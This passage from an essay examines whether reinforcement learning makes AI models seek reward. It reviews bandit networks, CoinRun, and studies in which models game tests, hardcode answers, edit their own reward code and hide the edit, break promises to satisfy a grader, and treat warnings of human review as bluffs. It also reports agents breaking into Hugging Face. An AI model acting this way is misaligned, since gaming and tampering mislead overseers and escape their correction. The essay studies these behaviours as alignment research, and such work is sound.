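Botvinick had helped run experiments of this kind, reported in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016). The researchers trained a recurrent network with a model-free algorithm related to REINFORCE. The network's inputs included its last action and the reward that followed. In one experiment they trained it for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, with new reward probabilities in each episode, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new episodes. It lost less reward through bad choices than two standard algorithms for such problems, though more than the optimal one. Even in an easier version, where one arm gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the network performed at chance when the researchers removed the reward input.

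*Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022) found the same dependence in a network that modifies itself. The network adapted to a swap of two arms only when it received reward as an input.

*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if this kind of training reaches its optimum, the recurrent network mimics the Bayes-optimal policy, which weighs prior expectations and new evidence by the rules of probability. An original calculation with invented numbers shows how many failures that policy would tolerate.

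Suppose the good arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1, and there is a 1% chance that they have just swapped. The network pulls the arm that used to be good and gets no reward. That failure has probability 0.9 if the arms have swapped and 0.1 if they haven't, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 9. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 9 to 99 after one failure, 81 to 99 after two, and 729 to 99 after three.

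| Failures in a row | Probability of a swap | Expected reward from staying | Expected reward from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 88% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The network should therefore switch after the third failure. It has no reason to switch earlier to gather information, because both arms are equally informative. But if the arms had a 1% chance of swapping before every pull, instead of only once, the evidence after two failures would be almost evenly balanced.

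### What the example proves

The example shows that model-free training can produce policies that track reward. REINFORCE trained both of Branwen's networks, but only one responds to a change in reward. The difference comes from the network's memory, its inputs and the variety in its training. Knowing that an agent came from a model-free algorithm therefore reveals little about whether it responds to reward. This is a problem for readers who take the scope note as a guarantee about every agent trained with PPO.

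The example also counts against the boldest reading, that training is unlikely to produce reward-seeking to any important degree. If reward is an input and the rewarded action changes from one episode to the next, no fixed choice of arm does well, so training strongly favors a policy that uses reward to choose its actions. Training still doesn't produce such a policy every time. In a later task, Wang and colleagues' network had to learn which of two photographs brought reward, and 43% of training runs reached top performance with the better network and the best settings.

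However, the example doesn't show that any network values reward for its own sake. In the calculation above, every pull either multiplies or divides the odds of a swap by 9, so a running tally is enough to choose optimally. A mechanical counter could add 1 for each failure on the old arm or success on the new one, subtract 1 for the opposite results, and choose the new arm whenever the total is at least 3. It would make the same choices as the Bayes-optimal policy, but nobody would think it cared about reward. Branwen himself mentions that once the network had solved the problem, a one-line rule of this sort could replace it.

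Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments seems at first to show more. Their network had five pulls to spend on eleven arms. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the arm that gave 5. A reward of 0.2, for example, meant arm 2. The network learned to pull the eleventh arm first. That arm gives only 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random pick from the others. But over five pulls, this strategy yields 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average, while trying the other arms one by one until the good one turns up yields only 11.

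A fixed routine would do equally well by pulling arm 11 and then repeatedly pulling the arm it points to, even though the first pull looks like an investment by an agent that wants as much reward as possible. In that routine, the first reward is useful mainly because it identifies which arm to pull next.

The same distinction between reward as a message and reward as a goal applies to a trash robot. Suppose the robot can see when the person presses the button, and the person rewards binning the trash on some days and stacking it by the door on others. The robot learns to try the bin first and, if no press follows, to start a stack. It now tracks reward as the recurrent network does. One such robot might treat presses as information about what the person wants that day, while another wants the presses themselves. Both earn the same reward in training. If the person leaves the button on the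 floor, the second robot will press it, but the first has no reason to, since pressing it would reveal nothing about where the trash should go. A slot machine can't be used for this test because getting the reward is the whole task.

The recurrent network therefore provides almost no evidence against the not-the-main-goal reading. It comes closer to meeting the broader definition of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues use, because something like a belief about what brings reward guides its choices.

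*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined the plans of a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity and could decode where the agent would step and in which direction it would push each box. The agent formed these plans in advance and revised bad ones. When the researchers altered the plans inside the network, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

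This supports Branwen's premise that model-free training can produce a planner. But the plans that Bush and colleagues decoded are about boxes and squares, which is closer to what Turner would expect. This isn't strong evidence for Turner's view, because they chose those concepts in advance and were not looking for a representation of reward.

### Language models that see their rewards

Branwen has another reason for considering language models model-based learners. He argues that pretraining on human text teaches them to imitate people, who plan for reward in a huge number of settings. On his view, a model that is smart and knowledgeable enough will then optimize reward, whichever algorithm its developers use afterwards. This is a better argument than the one about obsolete algorithms (Turner conceded in 2025 that he had overlooked part of what pretraining contributes). But it assumes that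 people optimize reward, which is disputed.

Researchers have tested the narrower question of whether language models learn from rewards as the recurrent network does. In *Reward Is Enough* (not the paper of the same name that Sutton co-wrote), Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models their own earlier answers, each with a numerical reward, and asked them to try again. The answers improved as the list of past answers and rewards grew, without changes to the weights. The researchers concluded that language models can optimize reward while they run.

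*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, October 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Kwon and colleagues tested six models on four benchmarks and flipped, randomized or removed the rewards. The models improved almost as much as they did with unaltered rewards, even when the instructions told them to reason about the rewards. Wang and colleagues' network had fallen to chance without its reward input, so these language models were evidently doing something else. Kwon and colleagues think the models were learning from the earlier answers as examples.

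I find the later result more informative, because an improvement that comes with both more answers and more rewards could be due to either. That result makes Branwen's comparison between language models and the recurrent network look weaker, but it doesn't settle his larger claim, because a model could be bad at learning from a list of numbers and still be good at working out from a task description what its grader will check.

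### Do people optimize reward?

Both sides use humans as a test case. Turner thinks people are probably reinforcement learners in the relevant ways. On his account, a person who grows up with dogs comes to care about dogs, not about the reward signals in the brain that produced the attachment. They avoid wireheading because it would replace those values, just as most people avoid highly addictive drugs. But he also calls human behaviour the strongest remaining evidence for the other side, because some people value reward strongly and many seem to value it weakly.

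Christiano thought the comparison was weak because humans "do not appear to be purely RL agents". Evolution shaped the brain in many ways, and he saw no reason why the result should be entirely reinforcement learning on a built-in reward. To him, people's fear of death and their wish for their children to succeed didn't seem to fit that theory well. If something other than reward shapes what people want, their failure to pursue reward is weak evidence about what reward does to a trained policy.

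Byrnes doubted that the word "purely" meant much. The code for a model-based agent contains many parts besides the one that learns from reward, such as one that learns to predict observations, and programmers still call the whole thing a reinforcement learning agent. Byrnes thinks the brain works very roughly like this, though he called the idea a conjecture that others would reject. He accepted that reward isn't the only thing that determines people's goals, but thought it had an outsized influence.

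Byrnes's answer addresses the label better than it addresses Christiano's worry. If evolution built some fears and attachments directly into the brain, a person may act on them regardless of reward. Using humans as evidence would require knowing which of their goals came from reward, and neither Byrnes nor Christiano claimed to know that.

The scope note may also exclude people from Turner's claim. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who has studied dopamine and decision-making, argues that the claim doesn't apply to them because they are model-based learners, at least when they make important decisions. If he is right, Turner can't count people who refuse drugs as direct evidence about policy gradients.

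The brain may not fit neatly into either category. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a proposal that the prefrontal cortex resembles the recurrent network in Branwen's example, in that slow model-free learning produces a system that learns quickly by itself. The proposal explains why such a system can behave as if it were model-based. In a 2016 experiment, each first choice usually led to one of two places but sometimes to the other. When a reward followed a rare outcome, the network tended to change its first choice, because the other choice was more likely to lead back to the rewarded place. A learner that only repeats rewarded choices would not do this. Wang and colleagues cautioned that other explanations of the pattern are possible.

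### The experience machine

Herd says that Turner's claim doesn't cover people, and he goes further. He thinks humans do optimize for reward, but "we just do it badly". This seems to conflict with the way people sacrifice themselves for others, and with their response to a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences they liked for the rest of their life, while their body stayed connected to it. Most people say they would refuse. One reader made the same point to Branwen, writing that he, a human, would not leave his family for such a machine.

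Herd's explanation is that people estimate future reward crudely, by imagining a few vivid outcomes and roughly averaging how rewarding each one seems. The thought of a lonely family is so vivid and unpleasant that it outweighs all the pleasure the machine would provide. A more rational person would make a better estimate, so Herd expects sophisticated hedonists to get in. He likewise expects more capable model-based AI agents to optimize for reward more strictly and accurately, unless their designers take great care to prevent this.

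But the unpleasant thought may not be an estimate of future reward. Someone who knows they wouldn't feel their family's loneliness inside the machine can still refuse to enter it, because they care about what happens to their family and not only about how they will feel. Herd has to treat this refusal as a mistake about future reward, whereas Turner can treat it as a value that past reward helped to create. More intelligence would correct the refusal if it were a mistake, but would help the person protect their family if it came from a value. Herd's forecast about capable AI therefore depends on the disputed claim that the refusal is a mistake.

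Another commenter doubted that the pattern holds even among people. Many very rational people give up pleasure for what they value most, so intelligence can't have a strong effect. Someone who wanted to maximize happy days over a very long life would also have to treat the next few decades mainly as a means to later ones. That requires the ability to plan for something other than present pleasure, and the person could use that ability to pursue a different goal altogether.

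Pleasure and reward are also different concepts. Nozick's machine offers pleasant experiences, while reward in Turner's sense is whatever signal trains the brain. Herd more or less identifies fun with strong bursts of dopamine, but Turner says he doesn't know how pleasure and the brain's learning signals are related. A person could turn down the pleasure without choosing anything about the signal. Herd said he wasn't sure how anyone would test whether reward is the optimization target for humans.

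If people are reinforcement learners, those who refuse the machine are some evidence for the definitional reading and weaker evidence for the claim that reward is not usually a trained agent's main goal. People who organize their lives around a drug are evidence against the claim that learners hardly ever seek reward, and Turner accepts that such people exist. Human behavior also supports the non-optimality reading, since nearly everyone passes up intense rewards they could easily get. It doesn't bear on the claim that a reward function doesn't express what its designers consider good, because nobody designed the brain's reward system to record a preference.

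## What do experiments on trained models show about each reading?

Turner's claim is easier to test on artificial networks than on people, because researchers write a network's reward function themselves and can repeat the training with one thing changed, whereas nobody knows exactly what the brain rewards. The results strongly support the weaker readings of the title. Evidence on the bolder predictions is more limited, and some evidence from 2026 counts against the boldest.

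### An agent that runs past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on it with PPO, giving a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

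An agent that only runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a later run of the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, since the agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right past it.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall behind the coin. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it got there. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward and helps compute the updates. The critic predicted the most reward just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. So the policy learned to move right and the critic learned to value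 the wall, although the reward function rewarded neither. An agent built to pursue predicted reward may therefore not pursue what its reward function rewards, because the predictions can be wrong too.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at going for it. Rohin Shah's team replicated the basic result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The reward function was the same in all these runs, but the agents learned different things because the levels differed. When the coin is always at the end, the rewards can't distinguish the coin from the end of the level, just as they couldn't distinguish the trash from the blue wall. The reward function alone therefore can't determine which one an agent learns to pursue.

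In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze of keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys, which had led to reward in training.

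These agents prove the definitional reading. They also support the part of the training-signal reading that concerns the policy's goals, because nobody could have inferred "move right" from a rule that rewards reaching the coin. But they are very weak evidence for the bolder predictions. The CoinRun policy receives only the game's pixels, was never trained on text about graders, and can affect its reward only by reaching the coin. Its failure to seek reward is therefore little evidence about a language model that could describe its own grader. The policy may not have a goal at all, since a habit of moving right would produce the same behavior.

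### Correct answers that taught a model to cheat

The CoinRun agents went wrong in levels unlike those they had trained on. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, with Turner as a mentor, trained a model only on honest answers, and it cheated more on new problems of the same kind as those it had trained on.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that came with tests for the code to pass. One test in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that one input as a special case. The researchers told the model in the prompt to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and that it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. The model cheated in 28% of its answers. The researchers discarded those answers, checked the rest by hand, and kept 146 honest ones. They then trained the model on these answers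 with the instruction removed from the prompts.

After this training, the model cheated significantly more often than before. When the researchers left the instruction in, training on the same honest answers made it cheat less.

The reasoning that the model wrote before each answer probably explains this. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20%. In one text, it considered adding a workaround for the wrong tests, then decided to "initially implement the correct logic first". The final code contained no workaround, but training also made the thoughts about workarounds more likely.

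As in the trash robot's arithmetic, an update pushes less towards a choice that is already likely, which may explain why the instruction mattered. With the instruction in the prompt, the model was already inclined to think about the tests, so training on such thoughts changed little. But it gave honest answers only 72% of the time, so training on those could still make it more honest. Without the instruction, the model was probably already honest more often and thought less about the tests, so most of the change would have been in its thinking. This would also explain why the same data reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with. One commenter had guessed that the effect depends on how often a model cheats beforehand. Still, every model in the experiment cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it.

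Azarbal and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. This resembles REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for the answers they kept and 0 for the others. However, ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the prompt between generating an answer and updating the model on it. They say the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. The "perfect labels" covered only the final code, and a grader who also read the reasoning would have rejected some of the 146 answers.

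Turner called the result a win for the idea that reward reinforces the computations that lead to it, although he had withdrawn that description in 2022 as not true in general. A commenter under the post explained that training makes a written line of reasoning more likely through whatever internal change is easiest, which may not strengthen the computation that produced the text. The experiment is therefore evidence about written reasoning. Several readers asked for a version trained on the code alone, and Azarbal agreed that it would be very informative.

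The experiment does show that a rule for scoring outcomes doesn't fully determine what a model will learn from them. The same answers with the same labels led to more cheating under one prompt and less under another. Developers already use this in inoculation prompting, where they tell a model during training that an exploit is allowed, so that using it is no longer disobedience. Højmark and colleagues cite several studies in which this partly prevented reward hacking from making models misbehave elsewhere, though they add that it can still have undesirable effects.

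### Gaming the task and tampering with the reward

Neither experiment tests whether a model wants reward. People who think models do want it usually point to reward hacking, which is common in language models. In December 2025, Turner wrote that people kept asking him whether reward hacking meant that reward was the optimization target after all. He answered that the term "reward hacking" covers two different kinds of behaviour.

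In specification gaming, an AI earns reward through a solution its designers didn't intend, such as hardcoding the answers to tests. In reward tampering, it changes the mechanism that computes or records the reward, for example by rewriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number. A trash robot games its specification if it hides trash behind the bin, out of the camera's view, and tampers if it tapes down its reward button. Turner thinks that what researchers have observed is "basically pure specification gaming", and that his essay was never about that kind of behavior.

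It is not always clear what counts as specification gaming. One commenter described an AI that was supposed to speed up a program and overwrote the timer so that it showed zero. Another would count the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, and so call this specification gaming. By that rule, a robot that paints a clean floor on the camera lens is also only gaming its specification, even though it has attacked the equipment its grader depends on.

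Neither behaviour reveals a motive by itself. Højmark and colleagues point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their study, that a model can learn to mark difficult tests as skipped without ever reasoning about reward. Such a model would be acting from habit, like the habit robot. A model that constantly thinks about reward may still behave well if good behaviour is rewarded. Tampering is stronger evidence of reward-seeking, but as Pope observed, a robot might also seize the button to protect its present values.

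The best-known test of tampering is Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). The researchers trained a version of Claude on tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a task in which it could edit the code for its own reward. It did so very rarely. The paper reports 45 edits in 32,768 trials (0.14%), and in 7 of those cases the model also altered tests in a way that hid the edit. Turner puts the number of edits at 8 in 33,000 trials (0.02%), which is close to the paper's count of hidden edits.

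Turner regards this as exactly what his essay predicted. The result is evidence against the idea that training on lesser forms of gaming readily produces a model that will seize its reward whenever it can. But a model might leave its reward function alone because it expects someone to notice, or because its developers also trained it to be harmless, and in either case it could still care about reward. The result also gives the critics some support, since the model sometimes edited its reward function even though it had never earned reward for doing so.

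In an outside review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on whether they measured what they set out to measure and whether the results would hold beyond the laboratory. Two of the studies concerned reward hacking. Both found it, and in one, gaming simple tasks led to tampering that standard countermeasures didn't eliminate. The reviewers rated the evidence only "weakly plausible" because the rates were low and nobody had confirmed the behaviour under natural conditions. This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour, and the review covers models only up to mid-2025.

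In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents about what reward models prefer, and it then behaved in ways those reward models would score highly. So beliefs about a grader can shape a model's behaviour even when the model learned them from documents. But the researchers deliberately built a model with the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, so their result is not evidence of how often ordinary training produces such an aim.

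### What Turner changed his mind about

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and sometimes mention reward. Turner lists four things it could mean when a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward". The model may be using "reward" loosely for doing well. It may be repeating a pattern from its training text, in which AIs reason about reward. It may want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

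A model that seeks reward as a means to something else is like the approval robot, and one that seeks it for its own sake is like the signal robot. A model that imitates reward-seekers from its training text is harder to classify. If it does so consistently enough that the imitation determines its behavior, it isn't clear what would distinguish it from a real reward-seeker.

Turner also gave up one of his arguments from 2022. He had argued that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it took hold early in training, and that an agent wouldn't know about reward that early. This may be true of a robot that starts with random parameters, but a language model already knows about reward from pretraining, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the first update. Turner says he didn't realize this in 2022. The concession is substantial, since the clever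 robot in his thought experiment ignores its button because training never strengthened such thoughts.

He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, for three reasons:

- Pretrained models have learned the stereotype that smart AIs always chase reward. A model that takes itself to be a smart AI may act accordingly.
- Getting models to adopt the priorities their developers choose has turned out to be much easier than he expected. He thinks developers could make a model prioritize reward simply by telling it to, and could probably train it to do so as well.
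- Models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can build on it.

The ease of steering models is a reason to expect that someone could build a reward optimizer on purpose. It is not much of a reason to expect one to arise by accident, and might even be a reason for optimism. Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously. He would accept that he was wrong if a published result showed a system that met three conditions:

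- Offered a clear choice, it takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, in over 70% of cases and across diverse tasks.
- It learned this from standard reinforcement learning, not from an instruction to maximize reward or from examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

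To confirm the separate forecast about the cause, someone would also have to show that the behaviour doesn't come from text about misbehaving AIs, for example by reproducing it in a model trained without any text about AI.

The threshold makes "reliably" in Turner's old definition of a reward optimizer much more precise. But the requirement to influence the signal is new, and it makes the forecast harder to prove wrong. A model that always did what its grader liked, whatever its user wanted, would not count against the forecast if it didn't try to influence the grader. Including "deceiving" the reward process also blurs Turner's distinction between tampering and gaming. A robot that hides trash from a camera deceives its grader, but by that distinction it is only gaming its specification.

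One reader replied that current models already optimize for reward "in some very weak sense", citing OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It seems to aim at solving the task, and sometimes does strange things to solve it that training never explicitly rewarded. The task as o3 treats it is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, since it can include interfering with the tests. The reader thought o3 behaves this way only in certain kinds of coding work, and doubted that it would short-circuit its reward if it could. On this account, o3 is somewhat like the robot that values both clean floors and button presses, and the next question is how much weight it gives to each.

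### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure this with their two copies of a model. They used thousands of invented documents to give the copies opposite beliefs about the grader, because a model would probably recognize a false statement in its prompt as a test.

Changing a model's belief about what one authority prefers didn't isolate that authority's influence. In early experiments, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership agreed and adopted the style. The researchers therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what two authorities prefer. One copy learns, for example, that the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double ones, while the other learns the reverse. If the first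 copy uses single quotation marks more than the second does, the model is following the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the authority each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and note that the original model already favoured the grader. Comparisons between versions of one model are therefore more trustworthy than any single score.

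The main comparison covers four stages of o3's reinforcement learning, from a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little, so it wasn't simply becoming more responsive to whatever the documents described.

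In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then can't finish its task without it. The documents describe either a grader that wants the task done and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Breaks the promise if the grader wants the task done | Breaks the promise if the grader wants honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
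| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The last column is this report's own calculation from the percentages. It compares odds because a rise from 87% to 97% cuts how often the model keeps its word from 13% to 3%, while a rise from 40% to 50% cuts it only from 60% to 50%. Without any documents, the late model broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader wanted the task done, so the belief that changed its behaviour was that the grader rewarded honesty. With that belief it became honest, apparently to satisfy the grader, since the leaders in that version wanted the task done.

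Deliberate training in cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to alter the test files. When choosing between two styles of code, this copy shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The shift for a second model, Kimi K2.5, rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so a narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't explain the change.

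Ordinary reinforcement learning made a leading model much more responsive to what it thought its grader wanted, even where that conflicted with its developers' wishes. This is the best evidence so far against the reading that training is unlikely to produce reward-seeking to any important degree. But it comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The o3 that OpenAI released had also gone through safety training.

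The result provides almost no evidence for or against the not-the-main-goal reading, because the method doesn't distinguish signal robots from approval robots. It also doesn't satisfy Turner's forecast. The 87% is above his threshold, but it comes from one task with implanted beliefs, and the model broke a promise without interfering with its reward.

### Reasoning about graders

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) found that o3 and newer OpenAI models reasoned more about how their environment was graded or monitored as capabilities training went on, both in games and in tests of ability and alignment. One of the researchers later added that the rate of successful reward hacking had stayed very low over the same period, so a model can think a lot about its grader without cheating it.

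In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the prompt asks for one kind of number, while a stray line of data hints that a different kind will earn reward. Late in its capabilities training, o3 followed the hint more often than it had earlier, and more often than the released version did. It also followed hints about a "score" or a "grade", but not about a "cost" or a "loss", a difference that a habit of copying any conspicuous hint would not explain. It worked out a hint written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. When the prompt said that humans would read its reasoning if it disobeyed, it sometimes decided that this was a bluff.

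Anthropic has also looked for grader awareness inside its models. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of it in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This is more direct evidence than written reasoning, because the researchers changed the representation itself. But a reader of Højmark and colleagues' LessWrong summary quoted Anthropic's conclusion that the effects were "primarily superficial". They concerned style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misbehaviour when it suppressed the representation.

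METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face seemed mainly interested in their evaluation scores.

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (Nostalgebraist, 2026) argues that these findings are hard to reconcile with everyday experience. METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way, but Nostalgebraist used it almost every day and wasn't sure of ever having seen it cheat. Nobody would pay for a model that sought reward in everything it did, because it would spend much of its time looking for answer keys that don't exist.

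Nostalgebraist distinguishes reflexes that reward has trained into a model, like the habit robot's, from flexible pursuit of reward, like that of the approval and signal robots. Only pursuit adapts when new evidence removes the reason for a behaviour. For example, a model may keep overstating its success even after a user has convinced it that they dislike this. That is a reflex, because a model trying to please the user would stop. Nostalgebraist thinks that nearly all the bad behaviour that reinforcement learning causes in everyday use is reflex, and that pursuit appears mainly when a model seems to be in a graded test.

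A researcher who had worked on the studies of o3 objected that models often cheat in ordinary coding too, and that Nostalgebraist relied too much on personal experience. Nostalgebraist accepted that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and that other users may see more cheating. Another commenter suggested that cheating depends on supervision. A model behaved well when this commenter watched it closely, but when left to work for hours until a few hundred tests passed, it might declare 15 of them impossible and hardcode the answers to 10 more.

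If reward-seeking depends this much on the situation, a model's conversations with users could support both bold predictions while its behaviour in training counted against at least one of them.

### Separating the motives

A model that plainly follows its grader could have different reasons for doing so, and researchers disagree about whether they can already tell which reason applies. In the discussion of the toy environment, one commenter argued that only a model that wants reward in the present episode would cheat so openly. The commenter reasoned that a model with long-term plans would hide its willingness to cheat, because developers might train that willingness away. The researcher who presented the environment replied that a model with long-term plans could correctly judge that its developers would release it anyway. Companies do release models that cheat, so open cheating is only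 weak evidence that a model has no aim beyond reward in the present episode.

The promise to stop scrapping robots suggests a better test. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same conflicting beliefs about its grader and its developers, but different beliefs about what the score is for. One copy would learn that scores decide how developers retrain and release models. The other would learn that the grader gives scores but nobody uses them. If only the copy that believed scores had consequences broke its promise, it would be seeking approval as a means, like the approval robot. If both copies broke it, the model might value the score for its own sake.

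A model that kept breaking its promise would be harder to interpret than one that stopped. The same researcher suggested that a model that first sought reward to gain power might come to seek reward as a rule of thumb, without thinking about power each time. It would then keep pleasing a grader whose scores had no consequences, and so look like a signal robot. The researchers would also have to check that the model believed nobody used the scores, since o3 was ready to dismiss a warning about human review as a bluff.

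To find out whether reward is the model's main goal, researchers would also have to offer it small gains in reward for large failures at the task and large gains for small failures, and see where its choice changes. A robot that leaves one piece of trash behind for five button presses and a robot that leaves the whole floor dirty for one press both seek reward, but only the second clearly values reward above everything else.

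## What follows for AI safety from each reading?

Turner gave practical advice in *Reward is not the optimization target* in 2022, long before anyone could run tests like these. He had come to regard any reasoning that assumes AIs will optimize reward as suspect "until otherwise supported". He thought wireheading had never been a likely problem for agents trained by reinforcement learning, and he wanted designers to stop worrying about finding objectives that are safe to maximize.

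The definitional reading is enough to support the advice about suspect reasoning. It shows that any argument that goes straight from "we will train it with reward" to "it will want reward" is missing a step. The selection argument or an experiment might supply that step. Ngo objected that Turner was assuming people had used the premise in the mistaken way, and asked him to check first whether their claims were consistent with his point. The objection is fair, because the definitional reading shows that the step is needed but not which published arguments leave it out.

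Turner's conclusion about wireheading needs the much stronger unlikely-to-be-learned reading. The not-the-main-goal reading isn't enough, because a robot whose main goal isn't reward might still seize its button. The approval robot would do it to avoid the scrapyard, and the robot that values a press at 0.2 would do it if presses came fast enough. Even the stronger reading doesn't rule out Pope's robot, which takes the button only to protect its present values. Turner did make an exception for cases where someone has a specific story of how an agent would come to seek reward, and his later concession about pretraining supplies the first part of such a story.

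Turner advised giving up on safe objectives on the grounds that training won't produce an agent that maximizes its reward function. The non-optimality reading isn't enough to support this advice, because the signal robot with the bad camera falls far short of the maximum reward and could still tape down the button. The advice also depends on a confident prediction that policies won't pursue reward very hard. Suppose there is a 5% chance that training produces a single-minded reward-seeker. A reward function that was safe to maximize would protect against that 5%, so designers should stop looking for one only if the search is hopeless or other work would reduce the risk by more.

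### Is it still worth improving the reward?

Alignment researchers often divide their problem into outer alignment, which means choosing a reward function that rewards the right things, and inner alignment, which means getting the trained policy to have the intended goal. Turner originally wrote in his essay that there was "only an inner alignment problem". He has since revised this to say there is "only one question", which is how to grow good cognition inside the agent.

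Ngo called the original version "a significant overcorrection". He accepted that, in theory, good cognition is in a sense all that matters. But designers mostly influence a policy's thinking by changing what they reward, and he thought "we have very few other mechanisms for doing so". They could make the reward depend on the network's internal activity, or use amplification, which helps people judge work they couldn't judge unaided, for example by breaking a difficult question into parts they can check.

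Turner answered that he had "relatively little idea" how to improve a reward function in a way that improves the policy's thinking, because he didn't know which rewards lead to which thoughts. An amplified reward might produce better cognition, but he didn't see how he would find out. Ngo replied that designers don't need to know the full mapping from rewards to thoughts to suspect that rewarding an agent for lying will make it less honest. Turner agreed, but he had taken Ngo to be making the more ambitious claim that amplified rewards are better in general. Ngo said amplification could simply be a way to make more common-sense improvements, such as catching more lies.

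By the end, Turner and Ngo differed less about what designers should do than about how confident to be that it would work. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, training on honest answers made a model cheat more, which supports Turner's doubts. The experiment supports Ngo too, since a grader who also read the model's reasoning would have rejected some of those answers. The CoinRun results suggest that Ngo underrated the alternatives, because moving the coin in 2% of the training levels changed what the agents pursued even though the reward function stayed the same.

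*Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two problems. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces bad behaviour because the reward function scores it highly. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task it is given. Correcting the reward function directly addresses misspecified-reward exploitation, but Azarbal and colleagues' result suggests that it may not prevent task gaming.

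Better reward functions are useful under either reading, but for different reasons. If training tends to produce floor robots, a good reward function helps give them the right goal. If it tends to produce signal robots, they will do whatever the function rewards, at least until they can reach the button.

### An agent that investigates its reward

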